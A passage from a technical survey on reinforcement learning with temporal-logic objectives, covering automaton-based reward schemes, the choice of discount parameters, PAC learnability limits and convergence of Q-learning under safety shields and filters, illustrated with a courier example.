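The shield keeps the courier out of the hazard, and the rewards must give serving both rooms the highest expected return. This is difficult because a Büchi condition concerns what happens infinitely often, while Q-learning discounts later rewards.

### Automata that an agent can follow

An LDBA for FG p, "eventually stay where p holds", has a waiting state, which it can leave only by jumping to an accepting state. It stays in the accepting state while p holds and moves to a trap state at the first label without p. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) defines the agent's extra action for this jump, which changes only the automaton state and leaves the agent where it is. An agent that jumps too early ends up in the trap and gets no more reward in that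 episode, but it can choose differently in the next one.

The agent has to choose the jump without seeing the future, and with some automata it can't always choose correctly. Suppose the jump is a guess about whether the next label will contain p, and the automaton accepts everything afterwards if the guess was right. This automaton accepts every sequence, because one of the two guesses is always right. It is also limit-deterministic, because there are no choices after the guess. But if a fair coin flip determines whether the next label contains p, the agent guesses right with probability 0.5, even though the specification is satisfied with probability 1.

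An automaton is good for MDPs if this loss never occurs, meaning that in every finite MDP, the highest probability of meeting the Büchi condition in the product equals the highest probability of satisfying the specification. The first probability can never exceed the second, since every accepted run satisfies the specification. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2023) stresses that only some LDBA constructions are suitable. It uses one that Sickert and colleagues published in 2016, which is deterministic both before and after the jump. For formulas with no "until" inside an "always", this construction produces automata whose size is at most exponential in the length of the formula.

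Earlier work used deterministic Rabin automata, whose size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. A Rabin condition consists of pairs of sets, and a run is accepted if, for at least one pair, it visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. Sadigh and colleagues (2014) gave each pair its own reward function and claimed that one of these functions would always lead to a good policy. Hahn and colleagues refute this with an example in which a robot on a 2×2 grid must settle in either of two cells and avoid a third. From the start, one action takes the robot to one of the two good cells, say with probability 0.5 each, and if it then stays there, it succeeds with probability 1. But each reward function rewards only one of the good cells, so a robot that lands in the other earns more by moving on and risking the forbidden cell, which lowers its probability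 of success to 2/3. With an LDBA, the robot can wait until it has landed and then jump to the matching part of the automaton.

### Why one point per accepting visit fails

The simplest scheme gives a reward of 1 at every accepting visit. Hahn and colleagues' sure policy accepts at the first step and every tenth step after that, so with a discount factor of 0.9 its return is 1/(1 − 0.9¹⁰), about 1.5. With probability 0.5, their risky policy accepts at every step; otherwise it never accepts. Its expected return is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, so the agent learns the risky policy.

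Raising the discount factor makes this worse, because the gamble's advantage approaches a factor of five as γ approaches 1. The sure policy earns more when γ is below about 0.5, but a γ that low discounts future rewards too heavily. For example, at γ = 0.4, a policy that accepts at the first two steps and never again earns 1.4, while the sure policy earns about 1.0.

### A jump to a rewarded sink

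Hahn and colleagues turn the Büchi condition into the goal of reaching a single state, a sink that they add to the product MDP. At each accepting transition, the run moves to the sink with a small probability r and otherwise continues. The agent earns a reward only in the sink, and its score is the probability of reaching it.

A run that keeps taking accepting transitions has infinitely many chances to jump to the sink, so it reaches the sink with probability 1, no matter how much time passes between those transitions. The sure policy therefore scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.5, which are their probabilities of satisfying the specification.

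The score can be too high because a run may jump to the sink before it settles somewhere it will never accept again. Let a be a policy's probability of satisfying the specification, p its probability of reaching the sink, and f the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles in an end component. Each of those transitions adds at most r to the error, so

a ≤ p ≤ a + r·f.

For example, an unshielded courier that always takes the shortcut finishes ten rounds on average before it falls into x. With r = 0.01, it reaches the sink with probability 0.092, within the bound of 0.1, although its probability of serving both rooms forever is 0.

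The rest of the proof relies on the product having finitely many deterministic stationary policies, one of which is optimal. Let δ be the gap between the highest satisfaction probability and the next highest among these policies. If r·f < δ for every such policy, no inferior policy can overtake the best one. If some policy satisfies the specification with probability 1, any r between 0 and 1 works, because a policy can reach the sink with probability 1 only if it satisfies the specification with probability 1.

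In practice r still has to be small. Hahn and colleagues tested a 41-state model with two chains. The first accepts at every step but ends in a component that never accepts, while the second accepts only at the end and then forever. They ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps. With large r, the learner assigned both chains the same value, so it chose between them at random and satisfied the specification with probability 0.5. With smaller r it chose the second chain, but its estimate for the first fell to the true value of 0 only at r = 0.0001.

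A policy can also fail even if it always picks an action with the best score. Suppose room b had a "wait" action that left the courier in b. Waiting once does no harm, so "wait" and "back" both score 1, but a courier that always waits fails. Hahn and colleagues handle such ties by choosing at random among the best-scoring actions, so that the agent eventually takes the useful one.

The reward also arrives late. With r = 0.01, a run needs 100 accepting transitions on average to reach the sink, which takes about 1,000 steps under the sure policy. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) replaces the late reward with an equivalent discounted one that gives the agent the expected value of the jump immediately. Each accepting transition gives a reward of r and multiplies all later rewards by 1 − r, while other transitions involve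 no discounting. After k accepting transitions, the agent has earned 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ, which is the probability that it would have jumped by then.

### Two discount factors

A discount factor of 1 between accepting visits causes a problem for Q-learning. In the closet, the value must satisfy V = 1 · V, which holds for any number. As Bozkurt and colleagues point out, a learner that starts with every entry at 1 will never lower any of them, so the closet keeps looking as good as the corridor. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) gives an example in which such a false solution leads to the wrong action. According to *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024), the true values are the only solution if the learner can fix the value at zero wherever the run can never accept again.

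Bozkurt and colleagues solve the problem by discounting slightly everywhere. In the form that Bozkurt and colleagues used in 2021, the scheme is:

- in an accepting state, the reward is r and the discount factor is 1 − r;
- in any other state, the reward is 0 and the discount factor is 1 − r².

The closet's value must now satisfy V = (1 − r²)V, so it can only be 0. A wrong starting value still fades slowly. With r = 0.01, halving it takes about 6,900 full updates, so it is better to start the table at zero.

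The proof that the expected return approaches the satisfaction probability has four steps.

1. After k accepting visits a run has earned at most 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ, so no return exceeds 1.
2. Suppose a stationary policy has settled in an end component where it returns to an accepting state, with n other steps in between on average. Its value v there satisfies v ≥ r + (1 − r)(1 − r²)ⁿ·v. Hence v is at least r/(1 − (1 − r)(1 − r²)ⁿ), which is roughly 1/(1 + n·r) and tends to 1 as r tends to 0.
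3. If the run takes m steps on average to get there, this lowers the value by a factor of at worst (1 − r²)ᵐ, which also tends to 1.
4. A run that accepts k times and then never again earns at most 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ, which tends to 0.

Satisfying runs therefore contribute 1 in the limit, and all others contribute 0. There are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so there is again a threshold below which the policy with the highest return also has the highest satisfaction probability. The argument works for any pair of discount factors if the loss per ordinary step becomes negligible compared with the loss per accepting visit.

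With r = 0.01, the sure policy earns 0.01/(1 − 0.99 · 0.9999⁹), about 0.92, and the gamble earns 0.50. The table compares this result with those for the other rewards.

| Reward scheme | Reward at accepting visit | Discount there | Discount elsewhere | Sure policy | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point per visit | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Sink, paid in advance | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
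| Two discount factors | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Discounting ordinary steps can lead the agent to choose the wrong policy. If the sure policy accepted only every 103 steps, it would earn slightly less than 0.50 at r = 0.01, and the agent would gamble instead. This never happens with the sink scheme, but the two-discount scheme needs a smaller r when accepting visits are far apart. With r = 0.0001, even a policy that accepts every 1,000 steps earns 0.91.

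Bozkurt and colleagues tested their 2019 method on a grid world with 20 cells and a four-state automaton, which gives a product of only 80 states. They used discount factors of 0.99 and 0.99999. After 100,000 episodes of 100 steps, or ten million steps in total, the learner had found the optimal policy. Its estimates in the two cells with a true satisfaction probability of 0.8 were 0.79 and 0.81.

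### Several accepting sets

An ordinary Büchi automaton for visiting five rooms repeatedly can track them in a fixed order, so a visit to room 4 earns no reward when room 1 is next. A generalised Büchi automaton has several accepting sets, here one for each room, and an accepting run must visit every set infinitely often.

Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate reward progress on such a condition with an accepting frontier, a list of the sets the run still has to visit in the current round. The list starts with all the sets. Visiting a set on the list earns a reward and removes that set, so further visits to it earn nothing while it is off the list. When the run visits the last set on the list, the next round begins. The agent can serve the rooms in any order, but it cannot collect rewards forever by going back and forth between two of them.

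A run earns infinitely many rewards exactly when it visits every set infinitely often, so the frontier reduces the generalised condition to an ordinary one. But combining a constant reward with a constant discount factor brings back the gamble. Hasanbeig and colleagues suggest one way to tune the discount factor, which is to set it to a constant below 1 at rewarded states and to 1 elsewhere. If the reward is r and that constant is 1 − r, the calculation is the same as for the sink with its reward given in advance, and it has the same problem of false solutions in dead ends.

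The learner must also observe what is on the frontier. At a junction between two rooms, for example, the courier should turn left if the left room is still on the frontier and right otherwise, but the junction looks the same in both cases. *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) therefore augments the automaton with a record of the visited sets. With five sets there are 31 possible non-empty frontiers, so allowing any order makes the product larger.

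*Mungojerrie* (2021) describes a tool that automatically builds the product and offers several of these reward schemes. All but one of its automaton-based schemes guarantee that the policy with the highest return also has the highest satisfaction probability.

### Reward machines for finite tasks

Some liveness parts require something only once, such as "collect a parcel in room a, then deliver it to room b". Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018 for such structured tasks. In this example, the machine starts in a state "no parcel", moves to "carrying" when the agent collects the parcel, and moves to "done" when the agent delivers it. The machine then outputs a reward of 1 and the episode ends.

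Discounting can also make the agent prefer a less reliable route. With γ = 0.9, a route that always delivers after 20 steps earns 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, while a five-step route that succeeds half the time earns about 0.30 on average. With γ = 0.99, the values are about 0.82 and 0.48, so the agent prefers the reliable route. Like r, the discount factor has to suit the environment.

The designer knows the automaton in advance, so the learner can update several table entries from a single step. Suppose the courier goes from b back to a while its three-state automaton for GF p ∧ GF q is in state 1. The automaton moves to state 2, and the learner updates the entry for (b, 1). The same step would have taken the automaton from state 0 or state 2 to state 0, so the learner can also update (b, 0) and (b, 2) with the rewards those transitions would have earned.

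These simulated updates are valid samples because the environment's probabilities do not depend on the automaton state. The automaton for the courier with a deadline has 303 states, so one real step gives 303 updates. The jumps of an LDBA need no real step, since their outcome is known. But the method gives no new information about the environment, so the agent still has to try each action in each room.

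*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) extends reward machines to specifications about real-valued measurements and real-time deadlines. Its machines have a Büchi condition and use automaton locations with clock values as memory. Any policy that reaches the maximum return of 1 satisfies the specification with probability 1. This guarantee is weaker than a limit theorem for every policy, because it does not cover tasks where the best achievable probability is below 1. In simulations with long-horizon specifications, the paper's agents learned faster and satisfied the specification more often than agents rewarded for how far their measurements stayed from a violation.

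### Long-run average reward

A learner can also avoid discounting by maximising its average reward per step over an infinite run. A reward of 1 per accepting visit still fails in general, because the gamble again has a higher average than the sure policy. This reward does work if the agent can get from every product state to every other, because the highest achievable average is then the same from every state. If a policy stopped visiting accepting states on some runs, it would average 0 on those runs and could not exceed the highest average on the others, so its overall average would be lower. The best policy therefore visits accepting states infinitely often with probability 1.

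This explains why Kazemi and colleagues assume that every state can reach every other and accept only absolute liveness specifications. A run that satisfies such a specification still satisfies it when any finite history is added before it. The automaton may therefore restart at any time, so the agent cannot get stuck in a bad automaton state. Restarts must be penalized, since an agent could otherwise restart forever and collect an early accepting visit each time. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) continues this line of work for tasks without episodes and combines the specification with a separate average-reward objective.

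In environments with dead ends, the reward must not depend on how often the agent visits accepting states. If the transition graph is known, one solution is to find the end components that contain an accepting state and choose one action in each of their states so that these actions keep leading back to an accepting state. Each chosen action gets a reward of 1, and everything else gets 0. The courier would receive 1 at every step for "corridor" and "back", and 0 in the closet. The average reward would be 1 for the sure policy and 0.5 for the gamble, which equals each policy's satisfaction probability.

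*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) proves that reward machines can translate every LTL specification into average rewards without changing which policies are optimal. Its learning algorithm solves a sequence of discounted problems, with discount factors approaching 1, and finds an optimal policy in the limit. This removes the need to choose r correctly in advance, but the learner cannot determine when it has solved enough of these problems.

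### How small r must be

The proofs show that a suitable r exists, but calculating it requires the transition probabilities, which the agent does not know. Suppose the courier's normal route takes 12 steps per round, and a faster route takes 2 steps but leads to the closet with probability ε each round. A safety shield allows both because the closet is safe. The normal route succeeds with probability 1 and the faster one with probability 0.

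Under the two-discount scheme, the normal route has the higher return exactly when (1 − r²)¹⁰ > 1 − ε, which for small ε means r < √(ε/10). If ε is 0.1, r = 0.01 is small enough, but if ε is one in a million, r must be below about 0.0003. The courier then needs more than 3,000 rounds, or about 40,000 steps on the normal route, to collect most of its return. A designer who doesn't know ε can't tell whether a given r is small enough. A shield can change the threshold by removing some of the policies the learner has to compare.

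### What finite training can guarantee

Even with a perfect choice of r, we still have to decide how long to train. A common standard is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which requires the learner to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a number of samples calculated in advance from the size of the problem and the desired accuracy. Alur and colleagues, and Yang, Littman and Carbin, proved that no algorithm can meet this standard for LTL specifications in general. Yang, Littman and Carbin showed that it can be met only for formulas that can always be decided within a fixed number of steps.

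For example, suppose a courier stands on a landing labeled both p and q and has two buttons. One button always leaves the courier where it is, and the other drops it into the closet with probability 0.0001. The courier does not know which is which. With probability at least 0.90, it sees no drop in 1,000 presses and must then choose a policy with almost no evidence.

Any run that stays on the landing forever presses at least one button infinitely often. So whatever policy the courier chooses, its success probabilities in the two possible worlds add up to at most 1, and in at least one of them it succeeds with probability at most 0.5, even though each world has a policy that succeeds with probability 1. More training does not remove the problem, since the drop could be even rarer. This is consistent with the convergence theorems, which guarantee the right policy in the limit but do not bound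 how much training is needed.

If the courier knows which transitions are possible, it can tell which button may lead to the closet, which resolves this example. A shield's designer already knows this for the safety-relevant part of the environment. But knowing the possible transitions is not enough in general. Suppose both buttons usually do nothing but sometimes lead to a working corridor or to the closet, with unknown odds. If these exits are rare enough, the courier again learns little from 1,000 presses about how the buttons' odds compare.

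A lower bound on the positive transition probabilities helps with both problems. If every possible transition has probability at least 0.01, an outcome that hasn't occurred in 299 tries of an action can be ruled out with 95% confidence. An algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues needs such a bound, as Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019) note in an earlier version of *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*. Bozkurt points out that this kind of method also has to store the transition structure it learns, which can take a lot of memory.

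*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a different quantity, the recurrence time, which measures how quickly a policy's behaviour reveals whether it satisfies the specification in the long run. Given a bound on the recurrence time, the number of samples its algorithm needs is polynomial in the relevant parameters. On the landing, the recurrence time grows as the drop becomes rarer, so a designer who can bound it has already excluded the cases that make the general problem impossible.

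## Whether learning still converges once the shield restricts the actions

A shielded courier never tries "shortcut", but Q-learning's convergence theorem still applies because removing "shortcut" from a finite MDP leaves another finite MDP. The learner can try every remaining action in it. The designer still has to check which policy the learner converges to. Several implementation mistakes can invalidate the convergence argument without causing a safety violation, so a designer who only counts violations will miss them.

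### The argument for a fixed, surely safe shield

Suppose a designer builds a surely safe shield before training and never changes it, and the learner uses the two-discount rewards. The argument then has five steps.

1. Form the product of the environment, the shield's automaton and the reward automaton, and delete every action the shield blocks. Every state in the winning region keeps at least one action, and the remaining actions keep their transition probabilities. The result, the shielded MDP, is a finite MDP.
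2. The reward theorem that Bozkurt and colleagues proved in 2019 holds for every finite MDP, whichever transitions are possible in it. For a small enough r, the deterministic stationary policy with the highest return in the shielded MDP therefore also has the highest probability of satisfying the liveness part.
3. Q-learning converges to the optimal values of the shielded MDP, because the rewards are bounded and every discount factor is below 1.
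4. Every run of the shielded MDP satisfies the safety part, so a run that satisfies the liveness part satisfies the whole specification.
5. A most permissive shield allows every surely safe policy. The learner therefore converges to the highest probability of satisfying the whole specification that any surely safe policy can achieve.

This maximum includes policies with memory. For a Büchi condition, some deterministic stationary policy in the product does as well as any policy with memory. Taking the product with an automaton that is good for MDPs preserves the maximum probability of satisfying the task in any finite MDP, including the shielded one.

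Alshiekh and colleagues gave the core of steps 1 and 3 when they observed that the shield and the environment together form a standard MDP, so any algorithm that converges on standard MDPs also converges with a shield. They had ordinary rewards in mind, so automaton-based rewards also require step 2. Bozkurt and colleagues proved a similar step in 2021 for a learner that prunes unsafe actions without a shield.

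The courier's shielded MDP has five reachable states and six state-action pairs. The courier has a choice only in (b, 1), between "back" and "door". With r = 0.01, "back" has a value of 0.99 and "door" has a value of 0.01, because "door" leads to only one accepting visit. Q-learning therefore converges to the policy that alternates between the two rooms, which satisfies the specification with probability 1.

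If the shield comes from a coarse abstraction, step 5 fails but the others still hold. The learner converges to the best policy the shield allows, which can be bad. In the earlier example where the abstraction did not distinguish room b from the ledge, a courier starting in b could only take "door". Q-learning still converges in that case, but to a policy that succeeds with probability 0.

### What the learner has to see

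The table in step 3 has an entry for each state of the shielded MDP, which includes the state of the shield's automaton. This is needed because the actions allowed in a cell can depend on how the robot got there. In *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, Chen (2023) describes a robot that moves in a 4×4 grid from the top left cell to the bottom right one and may never move right twice in a row. A move into the border leaves it where it is. In the cell to the right of the start, the robot may not move right if it came directly from the start, but it may if it got there by moving down, right and up.

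Suppose a post-shield replaces a forbidden "right" with "down", and consider the bottom-row cell just left of the goal. A robot that came from above reaches the goal in one move by proposing "right". A robot that came from the left needs two moves, because the shield changes its first "right" to "down" and the robot bumps into the border. A learner that observes only the cell has one table entry for both cases. The entry's value is an average that depends on how often the robot uses each route, which changes with the policy. If the learner also observes whether the last move was "right", the table covers 32 states instead of 16 and each entry has a single true value.

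With a pre-shield, the list of allowed actions reveals the last move in this grid, but it is not enough in general. Suppose the rule forbade three moves right in a row. In the bottom-row cell two steps left of the goal, the shield would allow the same actions to a robot that came from above and to one that has just made its first move right, although the first needs two moves to reach the goal and the second needs three.

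Alshiekh and colleagues say that one advantage of post-shields is that the agent does not need to know it is shielded. This is true for safety, but their convergence argument assumes that the learner observes the shield's state. They describe one exception, in which the rule concerns only the current label and the last label determines the abstraction's state. A shield with a single safe state is then enough, and the learner needs only the environment state. The courier's shield is of this kind because the current room determines which actions are safe.

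### Automaton jumps

A shield's list of allowed actions normally contains only environment actions, so a program that removes everything not on the list would also remove the jumps of an LDBA. With the automaton for FG p, the agent could then never reach the accepting state, so every policy would earn 0 and the learner could not distinguish between them.

The shield does not need to block jumps, because a jump affects neither the environment nor the safety automaton. For the same reason, a shield that enforces deadlines must not count a jump as a step, or a pending request would reach its deadline too early. Jumps reduce the learner's return very little, because the LDBAs that Bozkurt and colleagues used in 2021 need at most one jump per run, and with r = 0.01 a jump multiplies the return by 0.9999.

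### Exploring the allowed actions

With a shield, Q-learning's exploration condition applies to every allowed state-action pair the learner can reach. Chen calls this persistent exploration and notes that common exploration rules, such as sometimes choosing a random action, satisfy it when they give every available action a positive probability.

A learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate can fail even in the courier's small MDP. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and the courier happens to open the door in its first two episodes. The first episode gives the closet's accepting visit a positive estimate, and the second adds part of that value to the estimate for "door". The estimate for "back" is still 0, so the courier opens the door in every later episode. It stays safe but never learns that "back" is worth 0.99.

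The learner also needs resets, because the shield does not keep the courier out of the closet. Kazemi and colleagues ran Q-learning without shields in ten environments, using the rewards of Hahn and colleagues and those of Bozkurt and colleagues. They tried 200 randomly chosen settings for each method and ran each setting for ten million steps without a reset. In many of the environments, no setting led to a successful policy. When they allowed resets and tuned the settings by hand, both methods found optimal policies. With a shield, each reset must also put the agent inside the winning region and set the shield's automaton to the matching state.

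### The maximum in the Q-learning target

The 2019 algorithm by Bozkurt and colleagues takes the maximum over all actions in its Q-learning update, which is correct without a shield. Once a shield blocks some actions, the maximum must cover only the allowed ones, because the learner never tries the blocked actions and their Q-values stay at their initial values.

For example, suppose the closet also had a hatch that drops the courier into the hazard. The shield blocks the hatch, so if the table starts at 1, the hatch's entry stays at 1 and the closet keeps the maximum value. With r = 0.01, "door" then settles at 0.9999 instead of 0.01. "Back" also settles at 0.9999, because the blocked "shortcut" keeps its starting value of 1 in room a, so further training doesn't separate the two actions' values.

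In the two-discount scheme, starting the table at zero hides this mistake. No true value is negative, so a blocked action's entry of 0 never exceeds the value of an allowed action. But if the rewards include penalties, the allowed actions in a state can all have negative values, and the maximum is again the blocked action's entry.

The same restriction applies to the simulated updates for other automaton states. Suppose the courier has a 100-step deadline and its current request has waited 10 steps, so the shield still allows a long detour. In a simulated copy of the same step, the request has waited 98 steps, and only the direct route is safe. The update for that copy must take its maximum over the direct route alone, even though the shield allows both routes in the real state. If the shield would have blocked the courier's actual action in the simulated state, the learner should skip that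 copy.

### Average-reward learning without resets

Methods that maximise average reward without resets need a further check. Kazemi and colleagues assume that the agent can get from every environment state to every other, but a shield can make this false by removing actions. Suppose the only way back from b to a crosses a wet floor. Without a shield, the courier can get from every state to every other. A shield that forbids the wet floor still lets the courier go from a to b, since b is safe, but the courier can then never return, even if it learns in b that a was the better place to stay.

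They prove that the product also has this property by returning the agent to its starting state in the environment and then resetting the reward automaton. But the shield can block the agent's return, and the reset must not change the shield's memory, because otherwise Chen's robot could move right, reset and move right again. The proof therefore works only if the agent can return the shield's automaton to its earlier states by acting in the environment. Chen's robot can do this because any other move clears the memory of the last move right. The hospital robot can't, because once it has entered the contaminated ward, its shield permanently blocks the sterile ward.

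*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* makes the same assumption about the environment, so it needs the same check. A designer who knows the exact transition graph can easily do this by keeping only the allowed actions, adding the shield's state to the environment's state, and testing whether every reachable state can still reach every other.

### Why r may need a new value

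Step 2 guarantees that a small enough r exists for the shielded MDP. It does not guarantee that an r tuned without the shield is small enough. Suppose a courier can serve its rooms in three ways:

- The direct route crosses a wet floor, which the safety part forbids but which the courier can leave again. It makes an accepting visit every tenth step.
- The detour stays dry but has 500 non-accepting steps between accepting visits.
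- A lift takes the courier with probability 0.5 to a landing where every step is an accepting visit. Otherwise it gets stuck forever, which is safe.

If the reward automaton tracks only the liveness part, the returns are as follows.

| Policy | Allowed by the shield | Probability of satisfying the liveness part | Return at r = 0.01 | Return at r = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | no | 1 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
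| Detour | yes | 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Lift | yes | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Without a shield, r = 0.01 works, because the direct route has the highest return and serves both rooms with probability 1. With the shield, the learner must choose between the detour and the lift, and at r = 0.01 it chooses the lift. It then fails half the time, even though the detour is surely safe and always succeeds. The detour has the higher return only if r is below about 0.002.

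The shield did not change any of these returns. At r = 0.01 the detour already ranked below the lift, but this did not matter while the direct route was available. An r that ranks the best unshielded policy first may therefore still misrank the policies that remain once the shield rules that policy out.

However, an r that ranks all stationary policies correctly still ranks the remaining ones correctly after shielding. Ranking correctly means that whenever one policy has a higher satisfaction probability than another, it also has a higher return. The shield removes some policies but doesn't change the return or satisfaction probability of the others. Adding a shield can therefore raise the threshold below which every r ranks all policies correctly, but can't lower it.

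This comparison must include the shield's memory from the start. Chen's robot can act differently in the same cell depending on its last move, and a policy that does so is stationary only in a product that includes the shield's automaton. An r that correctly ranks the stationary policies of a product without that automaton may misrank these additional policies.

In the sink scheme of Hahn and colleagues, the detour scores 1 for every r. But if a shield removes every policy that satisfies the specification with probability 1, the policy the learner chooses can depend on r. Suppose the best remaining policy succeeds with probability 0.6 and makes its accepting visits only after it has settled, so it scores 0.6 for every r. Another policy makes ten accepting visits and then never makes one again. At r = 0.1, this second policy scores 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 0.65, so the learner chooses it. At r = 0.01,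 it scores only about 0.10.

A designer should tune r again after adding the shield. A policy that always succeeds has a return of about 1/(1 + n·r), where n is the number of non-accepting steps between accepting visits under the intended policy. If the transition graph gives an estimate of n, the designer can use this formula to choose r. With n = 500, a return above 0.9 requires an r of about 0.0002 or less, but lowering r slows learning.

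### Which action gets the credit under a post-shield

With a pre-shield, it is clear which action to update, but a post-shield may replace the courier's proposed action, "balcony", with "back". Alshiekh and colleagues update the executed action with the reward it earned and describe two ways to treat the proposed action.

One way is to give the proposed action the same reward as the executed action. "Balcony" then gets the same value as its substitute, because proposing it has the same effect. This also removes the problem with the maximum, since the entries for blocked actions describe what happens when the agent proposes them.

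The other way is to penalize the agent for proposing a blocked action. In the limit, this does not change the optimal behaviour, because the agent can propose the shield's substitute directly and get the same effect without the penalty. An optimal policy therefore never needs to propose a blocked action, though Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the learned policy may still do so. Since the penalty does not change the optimal behaviour, the penalized agents that settled on longer paths in the paper's 15×9 grid had probably not converged when training ended.

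Updating only the executed action can lead the learner to keep proposing a blocked action. Suppose the shield replaces "balcony" with "door" and every estimate in the table starts at 1. The courier proposes "balcony" but goes through the door and ends up in the closet, so the learner lowers the estimate for "door". The estimate for "balcony" stays at 1, so the courier proposes it again in the next episode, with the same result. To avoid this, the learner must either update the proposed action as well or choose only among allowed actions, which turns the post-shield into a pre-shield.

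Applying the penalty to the executed action is also a mistake, because "back" would then lose value each time the shield substituted it for "balcony". With r = 0.01, a round trip yields a reward of 0.01, so a penalty of 1 on one visit in ten would give "back" a negative value and make "door" look better.

The shield must also choose the substitute by a fixed rule. Alshiekh and colleagues allow a random choice whose probabilities depend on the environment state, the shield's state and the agent's ranked list of proposals, but the probabilities must not change over time. Otherwise, the effect of a proposal would change over time and the product would no longer be an MDP. For the same reason, the argument does not cover a shield that changes during training. If the rule is fixed and the learner updates its proposals, a bad substitute such as "door" slows learning but does not affect the best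 achievable result, because the agent can get any allowed action by proposing it.

### A theorem about safety filters

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem that also covers continuous states and actions. Its safety filter works like a post-shield. In place of the winning region, it uses the largest set of safe states in which the agent can stay forever, whatever outcomes occur. An action is safe if all its possible successors lie in this set. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one. The filtered MDP is the environment with this filter built in, so the agent can propose any action.

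The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that the safe set is closed and not empty, and that every training episode starts inside it. The rewards must be bounded, and the rewards, the transition probabilities and the filter must not change over time. There are also technical conditions for continuous spaces. Under these assumptions, Oh and colleagues prove three things:

- The agent stays in the safe set throughout training, whichever learning algorithm it uses.
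- An algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs also converges on the filtered one, provided that its conditions on step sizes and exploration hold there.
- If a policy's return in the filtered MDP is within ε of the best, then the same policy run through the filter is safe, and its return is within ε of the best that any safe policy can achieve.

The proof of the third claim compares two equations for the optimal value. Let φ(s, u) be the action the filter executes when the agent proposes u in state s. For any estimate V of the values,

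max over all u of [R(s, φ(s, u)) + γ · E V(s′)] = max over safe u of [R(s, u) + γ · E V(s′)],

where E V(s′) is the expected value of the next state after the executed action. The two sides are equal because φ outputs only safe actions and can output each of them, since it leaves safe actions unchanged. Applying either side repeatedly shrinks any error by a factor of γ each time, so each has exactly one solution, and the two solutions are the same. The best value with the filter is therefore the best value among safe policies.

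Oh and colleagues present their theorem as the first proof that a sufficiently permissive filter does not reduce the final return. For finite MDPs with an exact model, this follows quickly from what Alshiekh and colleagues had shown, since their shield allows every surely safe policy and a convergent learner finds the best of them. The theorem adds continuous spaces and an explicit comparison with the best safe policy. The filter uses only the current state, so if a rule depends on history, that state must include the safety automaton's state.

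The experiments used a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of safety tasks. In one task the car drives to a goal while avoiding pillars, and in the other it circles quickly inside a walled square. The experiments tested two filters, both built from neural networks. One simulates a fallback manoeuvre up to 100 steps ahead and accepts the proposed action only if the car can still come to a stop. The other uses a learned estimate of whether the current state is safe. The comparison methods were an unfiltered learner, whose episodes ended at each violation, and constrained policy optimization, which limits the expected cost of violations.

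Over five training runs per task, the cars with the simulating filter committed no violations. The filter with the learned estimate allowed some violations, but fewer than either comparison method. With the same amount of training, the filtered cars received at least as much reward as the unfiltered learner and more than constrained policy optimization.

These results support the safety claim more strongly than the optimality claim. Nobody knows the best safe return in these tasks, so matching other learners does not show that the cars reached it. In the circling task, the simulating filter also gave a clearly higher return than the learned estimate. Two perfect filters would have the same optimum, so at least one filter was imperfect or at least one learner had not converged. The threshold for the learned estimate was also chosen by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest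 return and fewest violations.

### Why a fixed discount is not enough

The theorem guarantees the best discounted return for whatever reward the designer chose, even a bad one. Suppose the reward is one point per accepting visit and γ = 0.9. If Hahn and colleagues' gamble and their sure policy are both safe, a learner choosing between them still converges to the gamble, which fails at the task half the time.

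Replacing this reward with the two-discount scheme fixes the problem if r is small enough. Oh and colleagues' proof still works with two discount factors, because both are at most 1 − r², so errors keep shrinking. The proof does not work for the sink scheme with its reward given in advance, where the discount factor between accepting visits is 1.

Even with a good r, a policy with almost the best return can be useless. Suppose the courier opens the door with probability 0.0001 on each visit to b and otherwise goes back. With r = 0.01, its return from (a, 2) is about 0.981, compared with 0.990 for a courier that never opens the door. But the courier that sometimes opens the door ends up in the closet with probability 1.

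The guarantee for policies within ε of the best return therefore can't replace the ranking argument in step 2, which compares deterministic policies. A deterministic stationary policy has the highest satisfaction probability if its return exceeds that of every such policy with less than the highest probability. The courier in the example must also stop exploring after training, because it will eventually open the door if it keeps trying random allowed actions.

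### When the unshielded optimum survives

Chen asks instead whether a learner whose exploration is restricted can still find what would be optimal without the restriction. In this work, a supervisor acts like a pre-shield, blocking actions based on the moves so far. The result applies to tasks with a goal state in a known, deterministic environment.

A rule covers the environment if, for every state except the goal and every action, some permitted sequence of moves reaches that state and then takes that action. Chen proves that a supervisor that exactly enforces the rule preserves optimality if and only if the rule covers the environment. "Preserves optimality" means that the learner has a positive chance of trying every state-action pair, so its table of values can converge to those of the unrestricted problem.

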